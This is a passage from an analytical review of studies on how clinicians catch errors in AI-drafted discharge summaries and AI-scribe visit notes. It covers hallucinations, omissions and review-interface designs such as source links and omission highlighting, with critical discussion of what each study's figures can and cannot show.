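| Penicillin allergy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The clinician missed an omission |

Assessing how clinicians check AI-drafted discharge documents requires the patient record, the AI draft and the signed document. With only the draft and the signed document, researchers can count edits but can't tell whether an unchanged sentence was correct or contained an error the clinician missed. With only the signed document and the record, they can find a wrong dose but can't tell whether the AI or the clinician introduced it. With only the draft and the record, they can measure the AI's accuracy but can't assess the clinician's review.

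Clinicians in the paediatric trial edited 83% of the drafts, but 20 errors remained. An audit of edits alone would have missed those errors and made the supervision look careful. All 20 could in theory have been in the ten drafts that nobody edited, but the primary care physicians who reviewed draft replies often edited a faulty draft without correcting its error.

A doctor may add something true that a parent said but nobody wrote down, and a strict comparison with the record would count it as an error. Clinicians may also delete a false statement just to shorten the text, so a deletion does not always mean they noticed the error. To allow for this, researchers would also have to count how many correct statements the clinicians deleted.

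A less laborious approach is to keep the raw drafts and rate their overall quality. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at Kyoto University Hospital, where 17 physicians prepared documents for six simulated eye patients. Specialists who didn't know how each discharge summary had been produced rated raw AI drafts 6.0 out of 10 on average, drafts that clinicians had reviewed 7.8, and summaries written without AI 6.9. Review evidently improved the drafts, although only one specialist rated each case. The scores don't show which errors the physicians missed.

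Editing can also make an AI draft less complete. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues tested AI drafts at a South Korean hospital. Six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes without AI and produced another 300 by editing AI drafts. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, average completeness was 4.34 out of 5 for the raw drafts, 4.23 after editing, and 4.03 for notes written without AI. The physicians may have cut details they considered unimportant, or lost some that mattered.

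### Why clinicians might miss a wrong abbreviation

Clinicians may have caught most of the invented claims because these clashed with what they remembered. A doctor who saw a child an hour ago knows that nobody took an X-ray, so is likely to notice a sentence about a normal one. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it starts from something the doctor wrote. For example, a doctor listens to a coughing child's chest and types "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, but the draft says "bowel sounds normal". The sentence is fluent and medically ordinary, so nothing about it prompts the doctor to recheck it.

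Other explanations fit the counts just as well. Invented claims may be easier to notice because they can take up a whole sentence, while a wrong expansion changes only a word or two. Deleting a sentence is also easier than finding the right term, so doctors may have noticed some wrong expansions and left them in, as one ophthalmologist did with the advice on hair washing. The two kinds of error may also have appeared in different parts of the documents, and doctors read some parts of a note much more closely than others.

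Yesil writes that doctors "skim past" the wrong expansions, but nobody recorded their gaze, so this too is a hypothesis. An eye tracker could help test it only if the text were widely spaced. Researchers could also plant invented claims and wrong expansions of equal length in the same positions, then ask clinicians what they noticed.

If doctors turned out to have read the words and seen nothing odd, giving them more time would probably help little, and it might be better to have the model leave abbreviations as the doctor typed them.

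### Hospital-course summaries at NYU Langone

An inpatient's discharge summary has to cover days or weeks, whereas an emergency visit usually lasts hours. The section called the hospital course describes what happened during the stay. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-drafted and physician-written versions of this section for 100 patients who had stayed four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York. The AI tool was built into the hospital's record software and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

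Ten residents edited the summaries to make them complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (hallucinations and other false entries). They had 10 minutes to read each patient's record and 3 minutes to edit each version of the summary, and the researchers did not tell them who or what had written it. The main outcome was the share of the text that residents edited, calculated as the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the length of the longer of the two.

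| Average | AI draft | Physician's version |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Residents removed almost as much text from the AI drafts as from the physicians' versions. The main difference was that they added less to the AI drafts, perhaps because those drafts had fewer gaps to fill. The edits are therefore not clear evidence that residents scrutinised the AI drafts less. By these averages, residents removed about a fifth of each AI draft, so deleting text at random would have removed about a fifth of the false statements.

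Eight attending physicians (fully trained doctors), all hospitalists, compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing their origin. They made 200 comparisons, two for each patient. In 52 of these (26%), they judged the version first drafted by a physician to have fewer confabulations, though usually they rated it only slightly better (43 of 52). They favoured the version first drafted by AI in 19 (9.5%) and saw no difference in the other 129. They also rated the versions first drafted by AI as more complete, but their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly.

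The attendings saw the summaries only after the residents had edited them, so these errors had survived the residents' review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small said that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The research article lists automation bias as only one possible cause of the errors, alongside the model's training data, how the tool processed the notes, the prompt and the study design.

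The caution is justified because nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents started editing. GPT-4 could not process a whole record at once, so the tool gave it summaries of summaries, in which events were often out of order. The AI drafts may therefore have started with more errors, and residents may have caught the same share of errors in both versions. The residents also didn't know which drafts came from AI, unless they recognised the style. If they trusted those drafts too much, it was probably because the text read well rather than because they trusted AI.

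The residents also had very little time. Reading a 282-word draft takes about 70 seconds, which leaves less than two minutes for checking and editing. Ten minutes is enough to read about 2,400 words of the record, or three progress notes of typical hospitalist length, but the average stay lasted 5.7 days. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that a short review of unfamiliar patients may have limited the residents' ability to detect subtle errors. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week might do better. These limits applied equally to both versions, so they can't by themselves explain why more confabulations remained in one than the other.

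Small and colleagues did not assess whether the remaining errors could have harmed anyone. NYU has since added links from each fact in a draft to the note it came from.

### MedAgentBrief on a Stanford ward

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, a system that ran on the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night, it drafted a hospital-course summary for each patient and emailed it to the patient's physician. Eleven hospitalists on a 24-bed unit could use, edit or ignore the drafts. Of 384 patients who went home, 219 (57%) had a final summary that included AI text.

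In detailed feedback on 100 unedited drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains that many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft or test results stored outside the notes. A physician who was on the ward that morning has a good chance of noticing such a gap. Other omissions were subtler. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' finding that some drafts did not fully convey doubt about a diagnosis or mention competing ones.

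These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed and reported, so they are probably too low. In a small experiment in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries alongside the source documents and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without software to help them, they found only about half of the omissions. If the Stanford physicians also noticed half, and each affected draft had a single omission, about 50 of the 100 drafts had one. The Stanford physicians knew their patients, which may have helped them notice omissions, but they were also doing their ordinary work.

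The sample also overrepresented drafts that physicians used. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of those drafts but on only 7% of the ones they didn't use. If they rejected drafts because of errors, most of those errors are missing from the counts.

The physicians themselves rated how likely each draft was to harm the patient, and how severely, if left unedited. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and potential for mild harm in 11, though they considered that harm unlikely in nine of the 11. (Stanford's article gives 21 instead of 11, but the ratings would then add up to 110.) One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not explain that the patient had already completed treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated infection. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and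 concluded that it posed no risk.

That review took place because a physician had flagged a problem. A physician who overlooked a dangerous error would have rated the draft as harmless, and nobody would have had a reason to check it again. The ratings are therefore good evidence that physicians rarely noticed dangerous errors, but much weaker evidence that such errors were rare.

More than 65% of the physicians thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The hospital's logs showed much smaller savings. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five spent less time in discharge summaries than before, by at most 2.9 minutes, and two spent more. According to Stanford University, the researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one. The logs may also have missed part of the saving, because they measured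 time in the discharge summary and not time spent reading old notes. If physicians saved time by reading fewer old notes, they cut back on the reading most likely to reveal an omission.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 among the ten physicians who completed both surveys, although scores rose for two of them. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes on the ward could have contributed to the drop. The physicians' ratings of their mental workload did not change significantly.

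Some physicians found the drafts most useful for patients they didn't know well. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, said the drafts helped with complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which the next doctor needed to know about. Drafts for such patients may also be the hardest to check, because a physician who has just met the patient can't rely on memory to catch an invented claim.

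### Few serious errors, many missed ones

Clinicians in the paediatric trial missed almost three quarters of the wrong abbreviations, yet reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy. Both results can be true if most errors are minor:

serious errors signed = errors in drafts × share missed × share of missed errors that are serious

Multiplying the first two terms (44 × 0.45) gives about 20 missed errors. If one in 100 such errors is serious, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 is. If one in 20 is serious, the chance is still 36%. Finding no serious missed errors in 58 AI-drafted documents therefore can't distinguish a low risk from one five times as high. A department that discharged 10,000 children a year with similar drafts and review would miss about 3,400 errors, of which about 34 would be serious at the lower rate and about 170 at the higher one.

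Clinicians may also have caught the dangerous errors and let trivial ones pass. That would partly explain the low harm and make the 27% catch rate for abbreviations less worrying. However, the junior clinicians who used GPT-4o were no better at detecting hallucinations when the stakes were higher, though they had less experience and saw only simulated patients. Researchers could test this explanation by rating the severity of every error in the raw drafts and calculating separate catch rates for serious and minor ones.

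Harm is also harder to detect than errors. Anyone who compares the texts can see a wrong abbreviation, but its effect may appear weeks later, when another doctor acts on it. The paediatric trial did not measure the children's longer-term health. Many errors will cause no harm, because the next doctor will understand the abbreviation from context or ask the family.

Even with these missed errors, AI-drafted summaries could be safer than the ones they replace. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini and half with the original clinician's summary. Twelve doctors who didn't know which was which would have signed off 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also found potentially harmful gaps or inaccuracies less often in the AI summaries. But if doctors tend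 to miss errors in fluent text, these doctors may have missed more of them in whichever summaries read better.

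## Visit notes drafted by AI scribes in daily practice

An AI scribe drafts a visit note from a conversation, so the doctor who reviews it often has only memory to check it against, whereas a doctor can check a draft discharge summary against the patient's record. In an online survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, 40% of doctors used a scribe in November 2025, up from 22% in August 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Australian government warns doctors over AI scribing tools*.

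### What 31 physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians, mostly in family and internal medicine, volunteered to use an AI scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts, but most rated fewer. They rated 356 in all, or 4.7% of the notes.

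The physicians checked each draft for three main kinds of error. An accidental omission was something they would have included in their own note but the draft left out. A hallucination was something in the draft that nobody had said. An accidental inclusion was something said in the visit but recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's. The physicians also rated the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

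| Severity rating | Omissions | Hallucinations | Accidental inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Drafts affected (of 356) | 64 (18%) | 41 (11.5%) | 33 (9.3%) |

Physicians also reported bias in four drafts. In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. These errors included omitting a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and wrongly telling a patient to stay on the same dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The remaining 94.7%, which Taylor and colleagues describe as free from significant errors, include drafts with errors rated 3, such as a false statement that the patient was on methadone.

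The percentages also seem to leave out errors that physicians considered harmless. The researchers give examples of errors rated 0, including advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave, but they group a rating of 0 with "no concerns" in their counts.

The figures on editing come from a different set of notes, because the scribe's vendor could supply them for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. In the median note, edits amounted to 9.0% of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The researchers don't say how many of the 960 notes were among the 356 that physicians rated, so we can't tell whether physicians corrected the errors they reported, or how many of the unchanged notes contained errors.

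The vendor calculated the share edited as

(words added + words deleted + words substituted) / words in the final note.

A physician who cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words scores 100% (200 words deleted, divided by 200 in the final note), although half of the draft remains. Adding a ten-word sentence about a missing allergy to the same draft scores only 2.4% (10/410), although that edit can matter more than the larger one.

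Physicians' average scores ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a similar spread among 207 clinicians. The 28 heaviest editors removed an average of 133 everyday terms, compared with about 17 for the 175 moderate editors. Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor editing for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. Because physicians differ so much, a hospital would have to compare each one's editing with their own earlier editing, and even then a decrease could mean that the drafts had improved.

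### Reported errors and missed errors

Nobody at UC Davis compared the drafts with recordings of the visits. The 18% is the share of drafts in which a physician noticed an omission and reported it:

share reported = share with an omission × share noticed

Physicians would report omissions in 18% of drafts if 20% of drafts had one and they noticed 90% of those, or if 36% had one and they noticed half. They would miss an omission in 2 of every 100 drafts in the first case and in 18 of every 100 in the second. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases, so it can't show how well physicians check drafts.

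Two features of the pilot may have raised the reported figure. Each physician decided what belonged in the note, so some of the omissions may have reflected personal preference. The physicians were also answering a survey that asked about each kind of error. In ordinary review, nothing prompts them to look for omissions, so they probably notice fewer.

In a simulation, residents who searched for errors found them in far more drafts. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from the conversation. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then searched the drafts for errors.

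The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 69% of the errors overall, 83% for one product and 54% for the other. For example, one draft recorded an ear examination but not which ear. At UC Davis, physicians reported an error rated 1 or higher in 32% of drafts. This rate may be lower partly because the UC Davis physicians overlooked errors, but the residents also counted errors of any severity, and the scribes may have differed.

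In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of errors found in AI scribe notes depends on the standard used to judge them. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to check the resulting 565 notes against the full transcripts. The models confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when told to reject an error if they could reasonably defend the note. They confirmed 79.0% of the same sample under lenient instructions that made it easier for a suspected error to count. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one confirmed error.

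Under their main, strict standard, Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and they note that this is close to the 18% at UC Davis. The similarity may be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the UC Davis physicians noticed nearly every omission. A lenient standard would have produced a higher figure from the same notes, and the strict one excluded genuine problems. When a physician on the research team reviewed nine important suspected errors that the models had rejected, all nine were real.

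### Remembering what the note leaves out

Biro, Handley and colleagues explain why omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can recognise a false statement while reading it, but has to recall a missing fact without a cue from the page. They did not test this explanation, but it fits with people generally finding it easier to recognise information than to recall it.

Two of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. A doctor can catch this error just by remembering that the consultation was by phone. But if a patient mentions near the end of a visit about knee pain that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, and the draft leaves this out, the doctor has to remember the remark to notice the gap, because the rest of the note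 is accurate and reads well.

Doctors can restore an omission more easily when it concerns something they always do. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Several said they often put back "pertinent negatives", symptoms they had asked about that the patient did not have. If a note on a headache doesn't mention neck stiffness, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone asked. A clinician who asks every headache patient about neck stiffness will notice the gap from habit. The same habit could also lead them to add the answer after a visit in which they forgot to ask.

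During the visit, many of the clinicians tried to prevent omissions from the note. They described a rash aloud when the patient only pointed to it, named examination findings as they went, or summarised the plan at the end. A spoken summary may also help the doctor remember the visit later. Guo and colleagues warn that using medical terms for the scribe could confuse patients.

Human review can work well when the errors are visible on the page. The narrative review *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are mostly wrong words, which a reviewer can see in the note. Unlike an AI scribe, speech recognition doesn't select which parts of a conversation to keep.

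Delay should make it harder for physicians to recall a visit. At UC Davis, the median time from the end of the recording to the start of the physician's rating was 3.9 hours, and a quarter of the ratings began more than 21 hours after the visit. A doctor who sees three patients an hour could see about 12 others in the median time. The physicians may have read some drafts before rating them, so they may have first checked those drafts sooner than these times suggest.

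Taylor and colleagues have both the delay and the rating for about 343 drafts, but they don't report whether physicians found fewer omissions after longer delays. Any such difference could be because the physicians who rated late were busier or had more complicated patients. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning physicians to review their drafts immediately or at the end of the day, and comparing both sets of signed notes with the recordings.

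### Review time as a stand-in for attention

None of these studies tracked clinicians' eyes. Researchers instead measure how long documentation takes, using the record system's logs of when a clinician types, clicks or has a note open. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, used time spent in notes as its main outcome. These times don't measure how carefully clinicians read the notes.

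Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 emergency visits at Stanford. Physicians spent a median of 152 seconds on documentation during their shift with a scribe and 215 seconds without one. After adjustment for differences between patients and physicians, the saving was 73 seconds.

The median note written with a scribe had 8,628 characters, or roughly 1,400 words, which would take nearly six minutes to read. The logged time, which includes editing, is only two and a half minutes, but the log stops counting after five seconds without activity. A physician who reads a 100-word paragraph for 25 seconds without touching the mouse may be logged for only five seconds. Emergency notes can also contain template text that the physician doesn't need to reread. The logs are therefore weak evidence that physicians didn't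 read their notes, and the 73-second reduction could come from less typing, less reading or both.

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, measured time very differently at 14 emergency departments in another US health system. They counted from when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in a finished draft until the clinician signed it, excluding idle periods of more than 60 seconds. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without a scribe, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with one and 18.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

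By this measure, clinicians spent over seven times as long on an AI-assisted note as the Stanford physicians did, but they probably didn't read seven times as carefully. The studies involved different hospitals and scribes, and they also treated pauses differently. With a 60-second limit, much of a conversation with a nurse can count as editing if the clinician moves the mouse now and then. The measure also excludes any reading before the first click, so a clinician who reads the whole draft, finds nothing wrong and signs would have almost no editing time.

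Neither study checked whether the notes were accurate, so we can't tell whether clinicians who spent longer on them caught more errors. Total times also don't show which parts of a note a clinician read, since a physician could spend two minutes rewriting the plan without looking at the medication list.

Logs are more useful for ruling out a full reading than for confirming one, because the time between opening a draft and signing it, including any pauses, limits how much the doctor can have read in that sitting. The University of California, San Francisco, has no technical check that a physician has read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine there, doubts that anyone stays fully attentive for the fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones.

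### Official advice on checking

Australia's health department has warned that quality assurance for scribes relies on clinicians reviewing the output before they upload it (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*). The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care describes this review in its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) and *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025). It says clinicians should check every summary for hallucinations, missing information, over-summarisation and bias, and correct any errors. They should do this during the visit or as it ends, if possible. The commission also warns them about automation bias and holds them responsible for the final record.

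The advice on timing makes sense if catching omissions depends on memory, but it is hard to follow. At UC Davis, three quarters of the ratings began at least 1.6 hours after the visit. Clinicians in one simulation cited by *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients would need 90 minutes of clinic time for review. The saving at Stanford was little more than a minute per patient. A clinic that wants doctors to check each note before the next patient comes in has to schedule time for it.

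Neither document cites evidence that such guidance changes how clinicians check, and none of the scribe studies described here tested it. The closest evidence comes from the chatbot trials in Pakistan, where trained physicians still did worse when the AI advice contained errors, although warning cues shown with the advice helped in a later trial. Those physicians were diagnosing written cases, so unlike clinicians using a scribe, they had no conversation to remember.

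A hospital that wanted to test the advice would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, because it couldn't rely on physicians' error reports. Suppose 36% of drafts have an omission and the advice raises the share that physicians notice from 50% to 75%. Reported omissions would then rise from 18% to 27% of drafts, and the scribe would appear to be getting worse even though the signed notes had improved.

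## Review designs meant to make errors easier to catch

Clinicians who are told to check every note for errors still have to find the evidence themselves. Some developers have tried to make checking easier by changing the software. They link each sentence to its source, hold back the AI output until the clinician has formed a view, mark doubtful or missing items, or use an eye tracker to suggest where to look again. A clinician has to look at an error, recognise it and correct it, and most of these designs help mainly with one of those steps. Few researchers have measured whether clinicians catch more errors with them.

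### Links from a sentence to its source

Source links mainly help clinicians recognize errors. A doctor who doubts a dose in a draft can click the sentence and compare it with the record without searching through a long note.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested links from AI summaries to the source notes with 46 participants, from medical students to senior doctors. Clicking on a summary sentence opened the original note alongside, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it. Each participant spent about half an hour on a video call reading summaries of invented patients' records, thinking aloud and choosing which sentences to check.

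Participants gave the software an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and said it saved them from scrolling through whole notes. But the researchers didn't measure how long the checks took, how accurate they were or whether participants noticed false statements. They had no comparison group and describe no planted errors. They don't report click counts, so we can't tell how often clinicians would use the links when nobody is watching. All three authors have a financial stake in the company that makes the software.

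The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar two lists are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for a sentence in the summary and one in the note, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Sentences with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The software links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in one note, and classes the match as verified if it scores at least 0.70. "Takes bisoprolol 5 mg daily" and "takes bisoprolol 2.5 mg daily" would probably score well above that and be wrongly classed as verified, although the first dose of this heart drug is twice the second. The link would still let a doctor spot the difference.

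Duke University's health system uses Scout, software that answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to the data behind it. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. In an earlier trial, a manual check of 187 claims found none that Scout had made up.

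A claim can have a real source and still be wrong. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. A link to the original wording would not have helped a reader who misread it in the same way. Before the task went into clinical use, Duke solved the problem by having the model copy medication text word for word and not calculate doses.

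According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone Health added source links after its study of AI summaries and plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians get the summary tool. The trial will compare note quality and time spent, but it can't isolate the effect of the links unless some clinicians get the tool without them.

Opening the source doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. In the dermatology experiment, most physicians who switched to a wrong answer thought a cited passage supported it.

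### Marking what the draft leaves out

A source link starts from a sentence in the draft, so it can't lead to a fact that the draft omits. *CARE* describes software that also checks the record for omitted facts. An AI model scores each sentence in the record for importance and for how likely the draft is to have left it out. The software highlights sentences that score high on both, and separately marks draft statements that seem unsupported. The researchers set the thresholds on documents with known errors, aiming to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unmarked on average.

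The three clinicians used the software in 37 of their 75 reviews. They found only about half of the omissions without it. In the reviews with the software, the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, and reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% includes any omission the software marked, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions when they had the software, an improvement that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the software, so the experiment doesn't show that the marks led to more complete summaries.

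Long records also produce many highlights. For one hospital's discharge summaries, the software highlighted an average of 236 sentences per patient, or 66% of the source text. At 15 words a sentence, reading them would take about 15 minutes. For transcripts of single visits, it highlighted only 15 sentences, or 29%.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI output

Clinicians who form their own view first can compare the AI output with it. This may have helped intensive care doctors in an experiment at Imperial College to reject dangerous doses, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment didn't measure how much the order mattered.

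Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and could revise. In both groups, the software could also compare the physician's reasoning with its own.

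| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing AI output | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI output first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone (1.1 to 16). They took 631 seconds per case and the other group took 688, but this difference was not statistically significant.

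These scores don't show which order is better for catching errors. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, so following it more closely would usually have raised their scores. Suppose that physicians who see the AI output first are right in 95% of cases where the AI is right and 30% where it is wrong, while those who answer first are right in 90% and 50%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the totals are

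AI first: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%

physician first: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 86%.

In this invented example, answering first better protects physicians from the AI's mistakes but gives a lower overall score. It would give the higher score only if the AI were right less than 80% of the time. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. After physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

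The order also changed the AI's output. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the software along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received them. An AI list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not always work, so it would be safer to generate the AI's analysis before giving it that answer.

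*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often and found it less helpful, but they took no longer. Less agreement is useful when the AI is wrong, but it does harm if radiologists reject correct output.

Bach and colleagues asked six Danish ophthalmologists to try a prototype designed to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It asked them to look at the case before the AI output, justify their decision, and consider the opposite. The doctors recognised the danger of anchoring but worried about the extra time. At their hospital, eye-screening patients wait for the result, and the doctor has an hour to finish after receiving the images. Some doubted that their accuracy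 could improve, while others thought the techniques might keep them focused or help with complicated cases. These were opinions about a prototype, not measurements of time or accuracy.

The objection about time is stronger for letters than for X-rays, because a doctor who writes the whole letter first doesn't need a draft. A shorter version, which none of these experiments tested, would ask the doctor to list drug changes and outstanding tests before opening the draft. This could also help the doctor catch omissions, because they would recall these facts before reading a draft that leaves them out.

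### Confidence marks, tick boxes and stated gaps

A confidence mark suggests which statements to check first. Neither the confidence marks that Levy and colleagues tried nor the certainty chart shown to pharmacists has been proven to help catch mistakes.

*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested two other kinds of help with ophthalmology residents who were looking for wet macular degeneration, a disease that can destroy central vision. One was a coloured overlay on the retinal scan, based on where specialists had looked. The other was a text box of suggested findings, which residents could keep, edit or delete. In the main experiment, eight residents read 15 eyes without help, 15 with both kinds of help and another 15 without.

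With help, residents recorded 5.4 findings per diseased eye instead of 1.1, and spent 2.4 seconds editing their comments instead of 7.2. They made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute. Accuracy rose from 83% to 93%, but that increase could be due to chance. Practice may account for some of the gain in speed, because all residents completed the rounds in the same order and spent the least time per eye in the final round, when they no longer had help.

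Residents kept 85.5% of the suggested findings, but this figure measures how often they accepted the AI's text, not how many wrong suggestions they let through. A smaller experiment with four residents gives a hint about missed errors. When the AI suggested "hemorrhage", a term outside its approved list that the researchers considered high-risk, residents deleted it 71% of the time. The term appeared so few times that this must mean five deletions out of seven.

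The gaze recordings also offer little evidence that residents simply followed the overlay. With the overlay but no text, their gaze matched the highlighted areas slightly less well than before. Many looked at the plain scan first and switched the overlay on later.

The residents asked for a different design from the one the researchers had tested. They wanted to see the scan unmarked first, then with only two or three marks and a reason for each. In the four-person experiment, three residents favoured a confidence score for each finding, and three favoured a link from each finding to the matching part of the scan. The software had neither feature. Li and colleagues recommend requiring residents to confirm every suggestion they keep, but they have not tested this either.

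*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports for patients with long-term conditions and puts everything the doctor needs on one page. Charts sit beside the sentences they support, and the doctor ticks a box to confirm the medications. The software notes any missing data in the draft and labels a case urgent if the patient has missed an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings.

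Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed about 8% of the content. They rated the time saved at 4.8 out of 10, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which doctors save no time because they remain responsible and must check everything. But the paper reports no measured review times, and the experiment doesn't show that the physicians checked everything. They reported no safety-critical problems, but nobody had planted errors to test whether they would notice one.

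A tick box can make a doctor look at the medication list, but a tick doesn't prove that the doctor compared the doses. Placing the box beside the current prescription would probably help more. Software that lists gaps in a draft can detect missing data, such as blood pressure readings the patient never took. To flag a test result that is in the record but not in the draft, it must first identify that the result belongs there. A fixed heading such as "Tests to repeat" would give the doctor something to check. It could also give false reassurance if "none" were wrongly entered under it, much as skipped entries in the Aachen X-ray template went into the report as normal findings.

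### Eye trackers that prompt a second look

*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes CoRaX, a system that uses a radiologist's gaze to help find possible misses after they have reported a chest X-ray. One AI model looks for abnormalities that the report doesn't mention. Another estimates which part of the gaze recording goes with each abnormality, and CoRaX highlights where the radiologist was looking at that time. The radiologist can accept or reject each suggestion.

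CoRaX highlights areas based on where the radiologist looked, so it is suited to findings that the radiologist looked at but didn't recognise or report. It can't point to a part of the lung that the radiologist never looked at.

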